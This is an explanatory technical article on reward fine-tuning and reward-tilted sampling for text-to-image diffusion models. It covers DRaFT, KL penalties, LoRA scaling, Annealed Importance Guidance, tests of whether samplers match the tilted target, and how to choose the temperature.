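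Reward gradients make training fast. On the aesthetic score, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient method DDPO. But backpropagating through more denoising steps did not help. The table gives HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 10,000 training steps. DRaFT-LV is a version of DRaFT-1 that adds light noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy, and sums the gradients.

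| Training | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |

Clark and colleagues found that the gradients explode as K grows. Clipping the gradients helped the 50-step version but did not close the gap with smaller values of K. They also found the DRaFT-1 gradient to be nearly at right angles to the DRaFT-K gradient once K exceeds 30. Truncation therefore moves the weights in a different direction as well as reducing computation.

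DRaFT-1 backpropagates the reward through only the last denoising step, but because all the steps share weights, training changes the others too. When Clark and colleagues switched the adapters on for only the last few steps, the images barely changed. The effect became substantial only when the adapters were on for at least 10 to 20 steps. How far training alters the early steps, which settle the composition, thus depends on how the network generalises across noise levels.

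### An optimum without the base model

For a given prompt, the trained generator's average reward can't exceed the highest reward of any image, and it equals that maximum exactly when every image the generator produces has the highest reward. If only one image has the highest reward, the optimal generator produces it every time.

Without the KL term, any mixture of the images that tie for the highest reward is optimal, so a generator that makes only one of them does as well as one that makes them all. So does a generator that makes images the base model never produces, if the reward model scores them as highly. The tilted distribution, by contrast, keeps tied images in their base proportions, however low α is.

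Jena and colleagues prove this result and call it the inevitability of reward hacking. Clark and colleagues had attributed the collapse they saw to flaws in the reward models. The proof shows that the optimum would be a single image even with a perfect reward, although that image would be a good one. The proof therefore explains the loss of variety but not the ugly pictures that often come with it. Jena and colleagues add that the proof makes no assumption about the fine-tuning algorithm, and they include DPO among their examples. But the proof assumes an objective with no KL term, so it doesn't cover DPO, whose ideal optimum is p*.

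### A generator that shrinks to a point

The smallest useful example is a generator x = m + sz, where z is standard Gaussian noise and training can change m and s. With the reward r(x) = −(x − a)², the average reward is

E[r(x)] = −(m − a)² − s²

Variety costs reward here, because any spread around a takes samples away from the peak. Gradient ascent in small steps gives

dm/dτ = −2(m − a) and ds/dτ = −2s

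where τ is the training time. Both the distance from m to a and the spread s shrink by the factor e^(−2τ), and the generator ends by producing a every time. Nothing is wrong with the reward or the gradients.

Now subtract α times the KL divergence from a Gaussian base distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s_0. For two Gaussians, the divergence is

log(s_0/s) + (s² + (m − μ)²)/(2s_0²) − ½

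Setting the derivative of the new objective with respect to s to zero gives

−2s + α/s − αs/s_0² = 0, so s² = s_0²/(1 + 2s_0²/α)

This is again the variance of the exact tilt. The term α/s prevents the collapse, since it grows without limit as s approaches zero.

### Why stopping early is not a temperature

Without the KL term, one can still stop training before the collapse. Suppose the small generator starts at the base distribution with s_0 = 1, and training stops when the mean has moved two thirds of the way to a, which is where the tilt at α = 1 would put it. By then s has also fallen to 1/3, so the variance is 1/9, while the tilted distribution has variance 1/3. The variances differ because early stopping reduces the standard deviation by the same factor as the mean's distance to a, whereas the exact tilt reduces the variance by that factor. Unless μ already equals a, no stopping time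 gives the tilted distribution at any positive temperature.

The result also depends on details unrelated to the reward. If the program stores log s instead of s, gradient ascent gives ds/dτ = −2s³, and the variance is 0.31 instead of 0.11 when the mean reaches the same stopping point. In a real generator, the learning rate, the optimiser and the rank of the adapters all affect the path, and nobody can convert their effects into a value of α.

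Another restraint is LoRA scaling, which multiplies the adapters by a constant below one after training and so moves the weights part of the way back to the base model. In the small generator, scaling back from the collapsed solution gives the same distributions as stopping early when s is stored directly. Jena and colleagues show that, near an optimum, LoRA scaling is equivalent to a quadratic penalty on the change in weights, in which the curvature of the loss determines how strongly each direction is penalized. Such a penalty measures distance between weights, but two generators with similar weights can have very different distributions of images.

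Even an explicit KL term may not restore the target. In practice, the "KL" penalty is the squared difference between the tuned and base networks' noise predictions. When the denoising steps are random, this penalty is a path KL if each step is weighted correctly. With the deterministic sampler that Clark and colleagues used, it instead measures how far training moves each image. In the small generator, the corresponding penalty is β[(m − μ)² + (s − s_0)²], and the best s is βs_0/(1 + β). The variance stays positive, but the result is again the Wasserstein solution rather than the tilted target.

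### Collapse in practice

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score with 45 prompts, each the name of an animal. The images improved at first, then became very similar to one another. Randomly disabling parts of the reward model during training, at rates up to 95%, didn't prevent this. Jena and colleagues explain that this failed because averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward, with its own best image. Clark and colleagues also tried a bonus for differences between images in a batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

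The gains were also partly specific to the reward used in training. Training DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2875, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2. Some models added elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' later comparison with Adjoint Matching, DRaFT-1 lost about half of the base model's diversity.

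Clark and colleagues compared the restraints by training on HPSv2 and checking how well the improvement carried over to PickScore. LoRA scaling worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty applied only at the last denoising step. Users can also adjust LoRA scaling after a single training run, whereas each KL weight needs its own run. But both preference models can favour the same narrow style, so agreement between them doesn't measure variety.

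Jena and colleagues tested eight KL weights from 0.1 to 50, and each run took 32 GPU-hours. SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10 on both rewards they tried. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1 when trained on PickScore. This hundredfold difference in weight between two models trained on the same reward suggests that these weights don't work as a common temperature either.

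### Letting the base model choose the composition

Jena and colleagues argue that both KL penalties and LoRA scaling restrain the wrong steps. The early steps choose among modes, so that is where the base model's variety matters, while the late steps add the detail and style that most preference rewards favour. Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), leaves training alone and mixes the two models' scores during sampling:

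γ(t) ∇log p_t^base(x) + (1 − γ(t)) ∇log p_t^tuned(x), with γ(t) = 1 − (1 − t/T)^n

The base model's weight, γ, falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the end, when only the tuned model has influence. With n = 2, the setting used in the user study, γ is 0.75 halfway through and 0.19 when a tenth of the noise time remains. Both models have to be evaluated at each step, but users can change the schedule without retraining.

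AIG was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each trained with DRaFT-1 on PickScore or HPSv2, with more than 149,600 images generated for each of the four combinations. It generally gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than KL penalties or LoRA scaling. The advantage was smaller for models trained on HPSv2, and LoRA scaling was competitive when diversity was measured by FID. In a user study, 36 participants cast over 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images for the same prompt. They preferred AIG to plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality, with no loss in how well the images matched the prompts. The study did not include LoRA scaling, which would have been a stronger baseline.

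AIG is named after annealed importance sampling, which moves samples through a sequence of distributions and weights them to correct for errors. AIG doesn't weight its samples. The last distribution in its sequence is the tuned model's, so if the samples had time to settle at every noise level, they would end up no more varied than the tuned model's. They stay more varied because a sample can't easily leave the mode it entered under the base model.

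This also means AIG roughly preserves the base model's proportions between modes, regardless of their rewards. For the lighthouse prompt, woodcuts would stay near 10%, although the target at α = 1 raises them to 43%. The diversity measures don't penalise this, because they use the base model as the ideal. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that AIG also assumes every mode has a high-reward region nearby, which is plausible for changes of style but not for changes in the number or position of objects, and that it did little to improve prompt-following.

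### One loss for many methods

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, write direct backpropagation, adjoint methods and policy gradients as one regression. Let s_θ be the score of the network in training, s_base the base model's score and s_old the score before the latest round of updates. The common loss averages

C_1 ‖s_θ − (s_base + Ψ)‖² + C_2 ‖s_θ − s_old‖²

over noise levels and noisy images, where C_1 and C_2 are weights that depend on the noise level. The second term keeps each update small. The vector Ψ is an estimate of (1/α)∇V_t, the exact correction that a sampler of p* needs, often multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

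| Method | Estimate of the correction, up to scale |
|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward gradient at the denoiser's one-step guess |
| DRaFT | Final image's reward gradient, carried back through all later steps |
| DRaFT-K | The same for the last K steps, and zero for earlier ones |
| Adjoint Matching | Final image's reward gradient, carried back by the adjoint equation |
| Policy gradients | Final image's reward times the noise added at that step |

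The shared form suggests a shared optimum, but this fails when the KL weight is zero. For DRaFT, C_1 is proportional to α, and Ψ equals G/α, where G is a multiple of the reward gradient. Writing C_1 = αc and expanding the square gives

αc ‖s_θ − s_base‖² − 2c G·(s_θ − s_base) + (c/α)‖G‖²

Training treats G as a constant, so the last term has no effect on the update. As α goes to zero, the first term, which pulls towards the base score, vanishes. Only the middle term remains, and following it is plain reward ascent. Lee and colleagues fit DRaFT into the framework using the version with a KL penalty, which Clark and colleagues tried only as a remedy for over-optimisation. Lee and colleagues note that the same gradient formula covers α = 0 for some methods, but that the decomposition into a base score plus a correction then no longer strictly holds.

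A smaller discrepancy remains when α is positive. Most implementations estimate the gradient of the mean final reward and add a KL penalty at the current step. They omit the current step's effect on the KL penalties at later steps, which the soft value includes. Lee and colleagues point this out and leave its practical effect to future work.

### Bias in one kind of estimate, noise in the other

First-order estimates, which use the reward's gradient, vary little from sample to sample, but those based on one-step guesses, such as ReFL's, are badly biased under heavy noise. A full DRaFT gradient avoids this bias but requires more memory and can explode.

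Zeroth-order estimates use only the reward's value. They rely on Stein's identity, under which the average of h(ε)ε equals the average of ∇h(ε) for standard Gaussian noise ε and a smooth function h. Multiplying the final reward by the noise added at one step therefore gives, on average, a multiple of the gradient of the mean reward. This avoids the bias that comes from using a blurry guess of the final image, but the estimate can be very noisy.

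For instance, if a step produces x + σε and the reward equals the result, the true gradient with respect to x is 1. The estimate (x + σε)ε/σ also averages 1, but with x = 1 and σ = 0.1 its standard deviation is about 10. Subtracting the mean reward, x, leaves ε², which has the same average and a standard deviation of only 1.4. Zeroth-order estimates are least reliable near the end of sampling, where steps usually add little noise.

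Lee and colleagues compared the estimates on a two-dimensional mixture where they could compute the exact correction. With a limited budget, the least biased estimate was not always the most accurate, because scoring an earlier guess can reduce noise more than it increases bias. Subtracting the mean reward reduced the error with no downside.

They redesigned several existing methods based on these findings. For first-order methods, they replaced the gradients at one-step guesses with gradients at finished images and gave more weight to high noise levels, where earlier methods had reduced the guidance to limit its bias. Rewards rose faster, and the trade-off between reward and departure from the base model was competitive. The new version is still an approximation because it skips backpropagation through the denoising steps.

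Lee and colleagues got their best-known result by redesigning TempFlow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that finishes several differently noised copies of each intermediate image to reduce the variance of its estimates. Their version concentrates these copies at high noise levels, the stage of sampling that determines which objects appear and where. With this change, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.97 using an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for TempFlow-GRPO. Lee and colleagues took TempFlow-GRPO's results from its published graph instead of rerunning it, so they could not compare how far the two models had moved from the base model. GenEval was also the training reward, and a model can score 0.97 on it while producing nearly the same image for every seed.

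## How can one test whether a sampler matches the target?

Most papers on these methods report a mean reward and a diversity score, but many distributions have the same values for both. If watercolours and woodcuts both had reward 2 in the lighthouse example, the target at α = 1 would have 43% watercolours and 22% woodcuts. A sampler that swapped these two shares would have the same mean reward (1.53) and the same effective number of kinds, but it would produce twice as many woodcuts as watercolours instead of half as many.

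Jain and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits shows the same problem. They asked for either even or odd digits, and rewarded each image by the highest log-probability that a classifier gave to any digit of the requested kind. In the even task, every legible even digit has a reward near zero, so the target keeps these digits in nearly their base proportions. The table averages results over the even and odd tasks.

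| Sampler | Mean reward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in gradient guidance | −0.002 | 0.572 | 0.123 |
| TDS | −0.001 | 0.576 | 0.053 |
| DAS | −0.015 | 0.603 | 0.031 |
| Particle sampler without gradients | −0.003 | 0.583 | 0.027 |
| DTS | −0.010 | 0.597 | 0.007 |

The rewards and diversity scores are nearly equal, but FID, measured against real digits, varies by a factor of 17. In the even-digit task, TDS generated too many 2s and too few 4s.

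### Three tests that follow from the formula

Let h(s) be the share of base images with reward s. Tilting multiplies the probability of all these images by the same factor, so their share under the target is

h*(s) = h(s) exp(s/α) / Z

This histogram test compares the sampler's rewards with the base model's reweighted rewards. The table shows this comparison for 100 lighthouse pictures with the original rewards (0, 1, 2 and 3) at α = 1. The last row shows typical counts for best of four, which has almost exactly the target's mean reward.

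| | Day photo | Night photo | Watercolour | Woodcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Weight exp(r/α) | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 20.09 |
| Expected under the target | 8.5 | 17.3 | 31.4 | 42.7 |
| Best of 4 | 3 | 21 | 42 | 34 |

The chi-squared statistic, which sums (observed − expected)²/expected, is 9.7. An exact sampler would exceed this only about 2% of the time, so 100 images are enough to cast doubt on whether best of four matches the target.

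The logarithm of h*(s)/h(s) is s/α − log Z, a straight line in s with slope 1/α. One can therefore check a sampler even if its temperature is unknown, as with a model trained with normalised advantages, by plotting the same log ratio for its samples. A straight line with a different slope means that the sampler tilts at a different temperature, and a curve means that it doesn't produce a tilt by this reward. Best of four gives a curve, with the slope between neighbouring kinds of lighthouse falling from 2.4 to 1.1 to 0.5.

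A weaker test needs only averages. With λ = 1/α and Z(λ) = E_p[exp(λr)], differentiating gives

d log Z/dλ = E_p[r exp(λr)] / Z = E_p*[r]

The mean reward of the samples must equal the slope of log Z with respect to λ, which one can estimate from base images. Since log Z is zero at λ = 0, the area under the curve of mean reward against λ must also equal log Z. For the lighthouses, the mean rewards at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 1.00, 1.55 and 2.08. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 1.547, close to the log Z of 1.548. Best-of-four sampling passes the test of the mean at λ = 1, but its reward variance is smaller than the target's, which equals the second derivative of log Z.

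Particle samplers provide another estimate of Z. If a sampler resamples at every step, the product of the particles' average weights at each step, including the starting weight, equals Z on average. Comparing this product with the plain average of exp(r/α) over base images can reveal a mistake in the weights but not a loss of variety, because the product can be accurate even when the final particles are all copies of one image.

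None of these tests can detect collapse among images of equal reward. A sampler that made the same woodcut every time would pass them all if it made woodcuts 43% of the time. The remedy is to compare images that have the same reward, because the target keeps them in their base proportions:

p*(x | r(x) = s) = p(x | r(x) = s)

At each reward level, the sampler's images must follow the same distribution as the base model's, and so be no less diverse. This equal-reward test does not check the temperature, so the unmodified base model passes it, as does best-of-n. A diversity score alone would miss the swap of watercolours and woodcuts, so one should compare the whole distributions. A sampler that passes both the histogram test and this full comparison matches the target, because the distribution of rewards and the distribution of images at each reward together determine p*. In practice, limited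 samples and imperfect image features weaken both tests.

### When reweighted base images stop working

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base model's lighthouse images is an etching with reward 6. Under the target, etchings make up 0.9% of images at α = 1, 23% at α = 0.5 and 99% at α = 0.25. A pool of 1,000 base images has about a 90% chance of containing no etchings. If it contains none, the reweighted histogram would predict no etchings at any α, and an exact sampler would fail the test. At α = 0.5, such a pool still has an effective sample size of about 170, even though it is missing 23% of the target.

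*Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026) bounds the expected Wasserstein distance between a reweighted sample and the true tilted distribution. The bounds depend partly on the average squared weight times the average inverse squared weight. If r/α is Gaussian with standard deviation s, this product is exp(4s²), which is about 55 at s = 1 and about nine million at s = 2. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but a reference made by reweighting base images is safest when the tilt is mild.

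*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses a reward-tilted target to evaluate image samplers. It standardises the reward and sets λ = 1, so each additional standard deviation of reward multiplies an image's odds by e. The reference images come from the same base sampler that the method steers, which keeps the base model's errors out of the comparison. The target is also the same for every guidance setting, rather than being defined by the nominal guidance strength.

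*ENCORE* (2026) multiplies ImageReward by 100, so if one image scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 22,000. The paper evaluates 32 outputs per prompt by reward, preference, prompt alignment and diversity. With a tilt this strong, testing whether the outputs follow the target distribution would require an impractically large pool of base images.

### Problems with known answers

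Closed-form targets avoid the need for a reference pool. If the base distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with means μ_i and covariances Σ_i, and r(x)/α = b·x, the tilt moves each mean by Σ_i b and multiplies each mode's weight by

exp(b·μ_i + ½ bᵀΣ_i b)

before rescaling the weights to sum to one. The formulas that Pachebat and colleagues give also cover quadratic rewards. The choice of reward matters, however. Theirs increases at right angles to the line between two equal modes, so the correct weights stay at 50/50 and the test can't detect errors in mode weights.

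Jain and colleagues used eight equally likely Gaussian modes with unequal rewards, which does test the weights, and a two-dimensional checkerboard. They compared samples with exact draws by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ come from one distribution, y and y′ from the other, and the kernel k measures similarity. For suitable kernels, MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. If k is 1 for two lighthouses of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the sampler that swaps watercolours and woodcuts has an MMD of 0.30, although its reward and diversity are perfect. DTS's MMD kept falling as the number of denoiser calls grew, which is what one expects of an asymptotically exact method. On their checkerboard, Dandapanthula and Boffi compared only the mean reward and total variance.

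An error in the relative weights of two modes increases a Wasserstein distance more when the modes are far apart than when they are close together. The usual version in high dimensions is the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects both sets of samples onto many random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances, which can be computed by sorting.

Bayesian inverse problems, in which one infers an unknown x from a noisy measurement y, offer harder tests with the same mathematical form. The log-likelihood of y acts as the reward, with α = 1. *Benchmarking Diffusion Annealing-Based Bayesian Inverse Problem Solvers* (2025) uses Gaussian mixtures as priors, so the posterior density is known. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, object that such mixtures lack the rare, extreme values of real signals and can make samplers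 look better than they are. They instead use 64-point signals with random jumps, some with heavy tails, and obtain reference samples from a Gibbs sampler, which redraws groups of variables in turn from their exact conditional distributions.

Zach and colleagues tested coverage on 1,000 signals. For each signal, they ranked a method's samples by posterior probability, kept the top 90%, and checked whether the true signal was at least as probable as the least probable sample kept. This happens about 90% of the time with exact samples, and it happened 86% to 92% of the time with Gibbs samples. In deblurring signals with Laplace-distributed jumps, plug-in guidance produced an average reconstruction whose squared error was within about 3% of the smallest possible, but its coverage was 1%. Coverage was still zero with an exact denoiser, so the neural network did not cause the problem. On signals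 with a few isolated jumps, plug-in guidance had 100% coverage, which suggests that its samples were too spread out. The researchers had tuned each method for its average reconstruction, so other settings might have given better coverage.

### A benchmark on physical fields

In *PosteriorBench*, Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods for inferring fields of thousands of values on four tasks: the permeability of a porous medium, the source behind a potential, the rock around a carbon dioxide store, and the structure of a light-scattering material. For each measurement, they drew a large pool of candidates from the prior, simulated each candidate's measurement, and weighted the candidates by likelihood. This is the same construction as reweighting base images by exp(r/α). In the carbon storage task, about 26,000 of two million candidates (1.3%) passed, and a fast neural approximation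 of the simulator made the search feasible.

The table lists the method with the lowest errors on each task. The first two errors measure how far the average field and the standard deviation at each point are from the reference.

| Task | Best method | Error in mean | Error in standard deviation | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permeability | DDIS | 0.062 | 0.413 | 0.200 |
| Source | DDIS | 0.141 | 0.307 | 0.257 |
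| Carbon storage | FunDPS | 0.142 | 0.295 | 0.202 |
| Light scattering | ES-MDA | 0.125 | 0.201 | 0.284 |

DDIS and FunDPS are diffusion samplers, and ES-MDA is a classical statistical method. Even the best methods estimated the spread less accurately than the mean. On the light-scattering task, a network with random dropout had a slightly lower error in the mean than FunDPS (0.155 against 0.161) but three times FunDPS's error in the standard deviation. When Yao and colleagues varied the strength of FunDPS's guidance on the source task, the strength that gave the best spread was often much lower than the one that gave the best mean.

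They checked the references by scoring the same outputs against two independent ones. Every score except the spectral one changed by less than 8%, which shows that the rankings are stable but doesn't establish what an exact sampler would score. By their formula, two sets of 100 equally weighted exact samples would have an MMD of about 0.1, so part of each value in the last column is sampling noise.

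### What carries over to text-to-image models

Tests on simple distributions such as mixtures and checkerboards can expose a wrong formula or a coding error, but a sampler that passes them may still fail on images. Tests based on rewards also work on images, since they need only images from the base model and their rewards. MMD and Wasserstein distances work if one applies them to image features. Measuring coverage by posterior density doesn't work, because nobody can compute log p(x) for these image generators.

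A related method, simulation-based calibration, needs no density. The tester generates an image with the base model, reduces it to a small noisy thumbnail, and uses the sampler to draw nine images that fit the thumbnail. The original is an exact draw from the distribution that the sampler should produce, so when the ten images are ranked by any score, such as brightness, the original should be equally likely to hold each rank. This works at any strength of tilt because the exact draw comes first and there is no need to search for one.

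A sampler that ignored the thumbnail would still pass the brightness test, because its images and the original would all come from the base model. The test should therefore also rank the images by how well they fit the thumbnail. With a preference reward, the sampler conditions on a viewer's approval instead of a thumbnail. Drawing images from the base model until a simulated viewer approves one is rejection sampling, which takes many draws when approval is rare.

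### Diversity scores and image features

LPIPS compares a network's responses to two images at matching positions, so it can count a shifted copy as a different picture. *ENCORE* reports the average distance between pairs of its 32 outputs, and *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) averages cosine distances between DreamSim features and between CLIP features. If the feature vectors have length one, the average cosine distance between independent images equals the total variance of the features. A sampler that only alternates between two images can therefore score the same as one that produces a continuous range of pictures.

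The Vendi score, which *ENCORE* computes from DINO features, is an effective number of different images. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between n images, divided by n. If every pair of images has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 3.2 for 32 images and 6.6 for 1,000, so Vendi scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes.

All feature-based tests depend on the encoder. *Steered Not Stirred* compares DINOv2 features and notes that equal feature distributions don't guarantee equal image distributions. Using two encoders, both different from the reward model's, gives some protection. FID also needs many images because it usually estimates a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Jain and colleagues used 5,000 images per class. MMD is practical with about a hundred images, though it will miss small differences.

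One should make these comparisons separately for each prompt. A pooled test can miss a model that makes only one fixed picture per prompt, because 100 prompts would still produce 100 different pictures. Pooling also distorts the weights, because Z differs between prompts. At α = 1, if one prompt's rewards are all 3 higher than another's, its images get about 20 times the weight, although p* does not give either prompt more weight.

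### A test protocol

The following test suits a fast text-to-image model and a reward whose distribution within each prompt is roughly Gaussian.

1. Choose 20 prompts that played no part in tuning the sampler. Generate 5,000 base images for each, with the same number of steps and guidance weight as the sampler under test. At SANA-Sprint's 0.2 seconds per image, this takes under six hours.
2. For each prompt, set α to the standard deviation of the base rewards. Keep 2,000 base images as a weighted reference, with an expected effective sample size of about 740. If the actual figure is far lower, raise α.
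3. Apply rejection sampling to the other 3,000, using the highest reward among all 5,000 as the maximum. About 120 should remain, and these are nearly exact draws from p*.
4. Generate 100 images per prompt with the sampler, each from a separate run, and keep them all.
5. Divide the rewards into five ranges that each hold a fifth of the weighted reference, so that about 20 of the sampler's images should fall in each. Compare the counts, means and variances, and use the nearly exact draws to see how much these vary by chance.
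6. Pair each of the sampler's images with the unused base image closest in reward. Compare the two sets by MMD on DINOv2 and DreamSim features. Swap the members of random pairs 1,000 times to find how large an MMD chance alone would produce, and average over prompts.
7. Compare the sampler's images with the nearly exact draws in the same way, but shuffle all the images between the two sets instead of swapping pairs.
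8. Run two samplers that should fail. Best of four has nearly the right mean reward, but the standard deviation of its rewards should be about 0.7α instead of α. Ten exact draws copied ten times each should fail the comparisons of image features.
9. If the sampler is supposed to be asymptotically exact, double its particles or chain steps and repeat steps 4 to 7. A discrepancy that stops shrinking while it is still larger than chance would explain points to a bias that more computation won't remove.

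## Should an image generator aim for the tilted distribution or the single best image?

A sampler can do well on every test of how closely it matches p* and still serve its users badly, because p* may be the wrong target. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) divides most methods for steering a frozen generator into those for sampling from the tilted distribution and those for maximising it. In practice, maximising usually means searching for the single image with the highest reward.

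### One picture or several

People often ask a generator for several pictures and choose among them. A prompt such as "a lighthouse" leaves the medium, lighting and composition open. Suppose 70% of users want a watercolour and 30% want a photograph, the base model makes both equally often, and users are satisfied if at least one picture is in the medium they want. A reward model fitted to their choices would score watercolours higher by log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so the tilted distribution at α = 1 would be 70% watercolours. The table gives the share of satisfied users.

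| Pictures shown | Watercolours only | Tilt at α = 1 | Best mix of independent pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| 4 | 70% | 92% | 94% |

With N independent pictures, the best share q of watercolours satisfies

q/(1 − q) = (7/3)^(1/(N−1))

which is the tilt with temperature N − 1. So a user who sees one picture should get the majority's favourite every time, α = 1 is exactly right for two pictures, and larger batches call for a milder tilt. This rule is special to two equally common kinds. A batch planned as a whole does better still, since two watercolours and two photographs would satisfy everyone.

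The example assumes that people differ in taste. The same 70/30 split would appear if everyone slightly preferred watercolours but chose inconsistently, and then including photographs would add little. Preference datasets usually record one choice per pair, so they can't distinguish these cases.

The case for the best image is strongest when a program can check the result. Suppose the reward is 1 if a sign in the picture has the right wording and 0 otherwise, and the base model succeeds 5% of the time. The tilt at α = 1 raises the success rate to only 12%, so 88% of the pictures still have the wrong wording. Lowering the temperature raises the success rate to 74% at α = 0.25 and 99.9% at α = 0.1. All correct pictures tie for the highest reward, so p* keeps them in their base proportions however low α is, and the target can be nearly always correct while remaining varied.

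A trained network may still lose that variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that can only approximate the target. With a reward of 0 or 1, the objective is the success rate minus α times the KL divergence from the base model. For example, a network that makes varied pictures with 99% success and a divergence of 3 would score 0.99 − 3α, while one that makes near copies with 100% success and a divergence of 8 would score 1 − 8α. The near copies score higher when α is below 0.002. The paper's argument concerns language models, but this algebra doesn't depend on the kind of output.

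### Rewards at their extremes

With a learned reward, an image may score highest only because the reward model overrates it. The danger comes from errors that grow on unusual images. If the errors were Gaussian and unrelated to the image's quality, the highest-scoring image would still be the best choice on average, though the gain in quality would be smaller than the gain in score.

*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) shows this danger in an experiment that steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward and evaluated the images with HPSv3, which wasn't used for steering. Feynman–Kac steering at λ = 10 raised the average HPSv3 score from 5.77 to 6.71. The particle sampler DAS at α = 0.001, a tilt a hundred times as strong, got higher ImageReward scores, but its HPSv3 average fell to −4.01. DAS also uses reward gradients,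 so the temperature isn't the only difference. Still, DAS nominally samples from a tilted distribution, so targeting p* doesn't prevent this failure when α is that low.

Someone with a good sampler of p* can also draw several pictures and keep the best, but a generator that makes only one picture can't recover the others. However, aiming for a single image can take less computation. The guidance method FMRG, which doesn't aim for the tilted distribution, needed far fewer network evaluations than a particle sampler to reach the same GenEval score.

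### Choosing the temperature

Much of the disagreement is therefore about temperature, but α means little without the scale of the reward. On FLUX.1-dev, Zhai and colleagues ran Feynman–Kac steering at λ = 1.5 with HPSv3 and λ = 10 with ImageReward, to allow for the different scales. The tolerances they chose for their own method imply that the best and worst of four FLUX pictures typically differ by about 2 points on HPSv3 and 0.67 on ImageReward. With those gaps, the steering settings multiply the odds of the best picture against the worst by about 20 for HPSv3 and 800 for ImageReward. For DAS they used α = 0.1 with HPSv3 and α = 0.005 with ImageReward, which give factors of about 5 × 10⁸ and 10⁵⁸.

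A calibrated temperature α would make reward gaps match people's uncertainty. One way to find it is to collect new choices between pictures from the generator in use, then fit the α for which 1/(1 + exp(−gap/α)) best predicts them. If pictures that lead by one point win 73% of the time, α is 1. If they win only 60%, α is 1/log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 2.5, and the tilt should be milder. The fit can correct a reward model that is overconfident about a newer generator's pictures. It doesn't determine how many pictures the user will see, and it provides no evidence about images very different from the ones people compared.

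The same α also tilts the distribution more for some prompts than for others. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 for one prompt and 2 for another. At α = 1, a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies an image's odds by 1.1 for the first prompt and 7.4 for the second. When the reward is calibrated, this difference is appropriate, because people hardly care which picture they get for the first prompt. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, as group-based reinforcement learning does, would turn those trivial differences into strong preferences.

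Fan, Wei and colleagues argue that any fixed penalty strength poses a dilemma, because a strong penalty limits the reward and a weak one risks reward hacking. Their method, Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization, weakens the penalty for samples with high advantages and strengthens it for poor ones, so no single temperature describes the result. It also relaxes the penalty where scores are highest, which is questionable if the reward model is least reliable there.

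### Does the tilt protect diversity?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every output the base model can produce. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is designed to collapse. Both describe the same formula. At α = 0.25, the lighthouse target still gives day photographs some probability, but only about 1 in 42,000. A user who asks for four pictures will almost certainly not see one, so giving every output some probability is too weak a definition of diversity.

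GX-Chen and colleagues instead call a target multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability. When the rarer of two modes has the higher reward, as woodcuts do, only one temperature makes them equally common. With many modes and unequal rewards, there may be no temperature that makes all the high-reward modes common.

This argument carries over to images, because the log-ratio identity holds for any output and learned preference scores almost never tie. At α = 0.001, tiny differences in score would leave only one mode. At α = 1, a score gap of 0.1 changes the odds by only 11%, so the argument counts against very low temperatures more than against tilting itself. *MIRO* (2025) applies the argument to image generators but overstates it, claiming that the tilt lowers both the entropy and the average distance between samples, which is true only at low temperatures. At α = 4, the lighthouse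 target is more varied than the base model by both measures, if the distance is 1 between different kinds and 0 within a kind.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward to repair the target. Their method, MARA, sets a threshold for good outputs and finds the good output z with the highest base probability. Every good output y then gets the reward

r(z) + α log(p(z)/p(y))

The bonus cancels the base probability, so all good outputs become equally likely. With a threshold of 2 and α = 0.25, the lighthouse target becomes 49% watercolours and 49% woodcuts, instead of 4% and 96%. MARA worked on language models and models of molecules, but image generators present two obstacles. Most give no reliable density p(y) for a finished picture. Cancelling the base probability also removes a safeguard, because a picture that the reward model wrongly scores highly would be as likely as a good one, however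 rarely the base model makes it.

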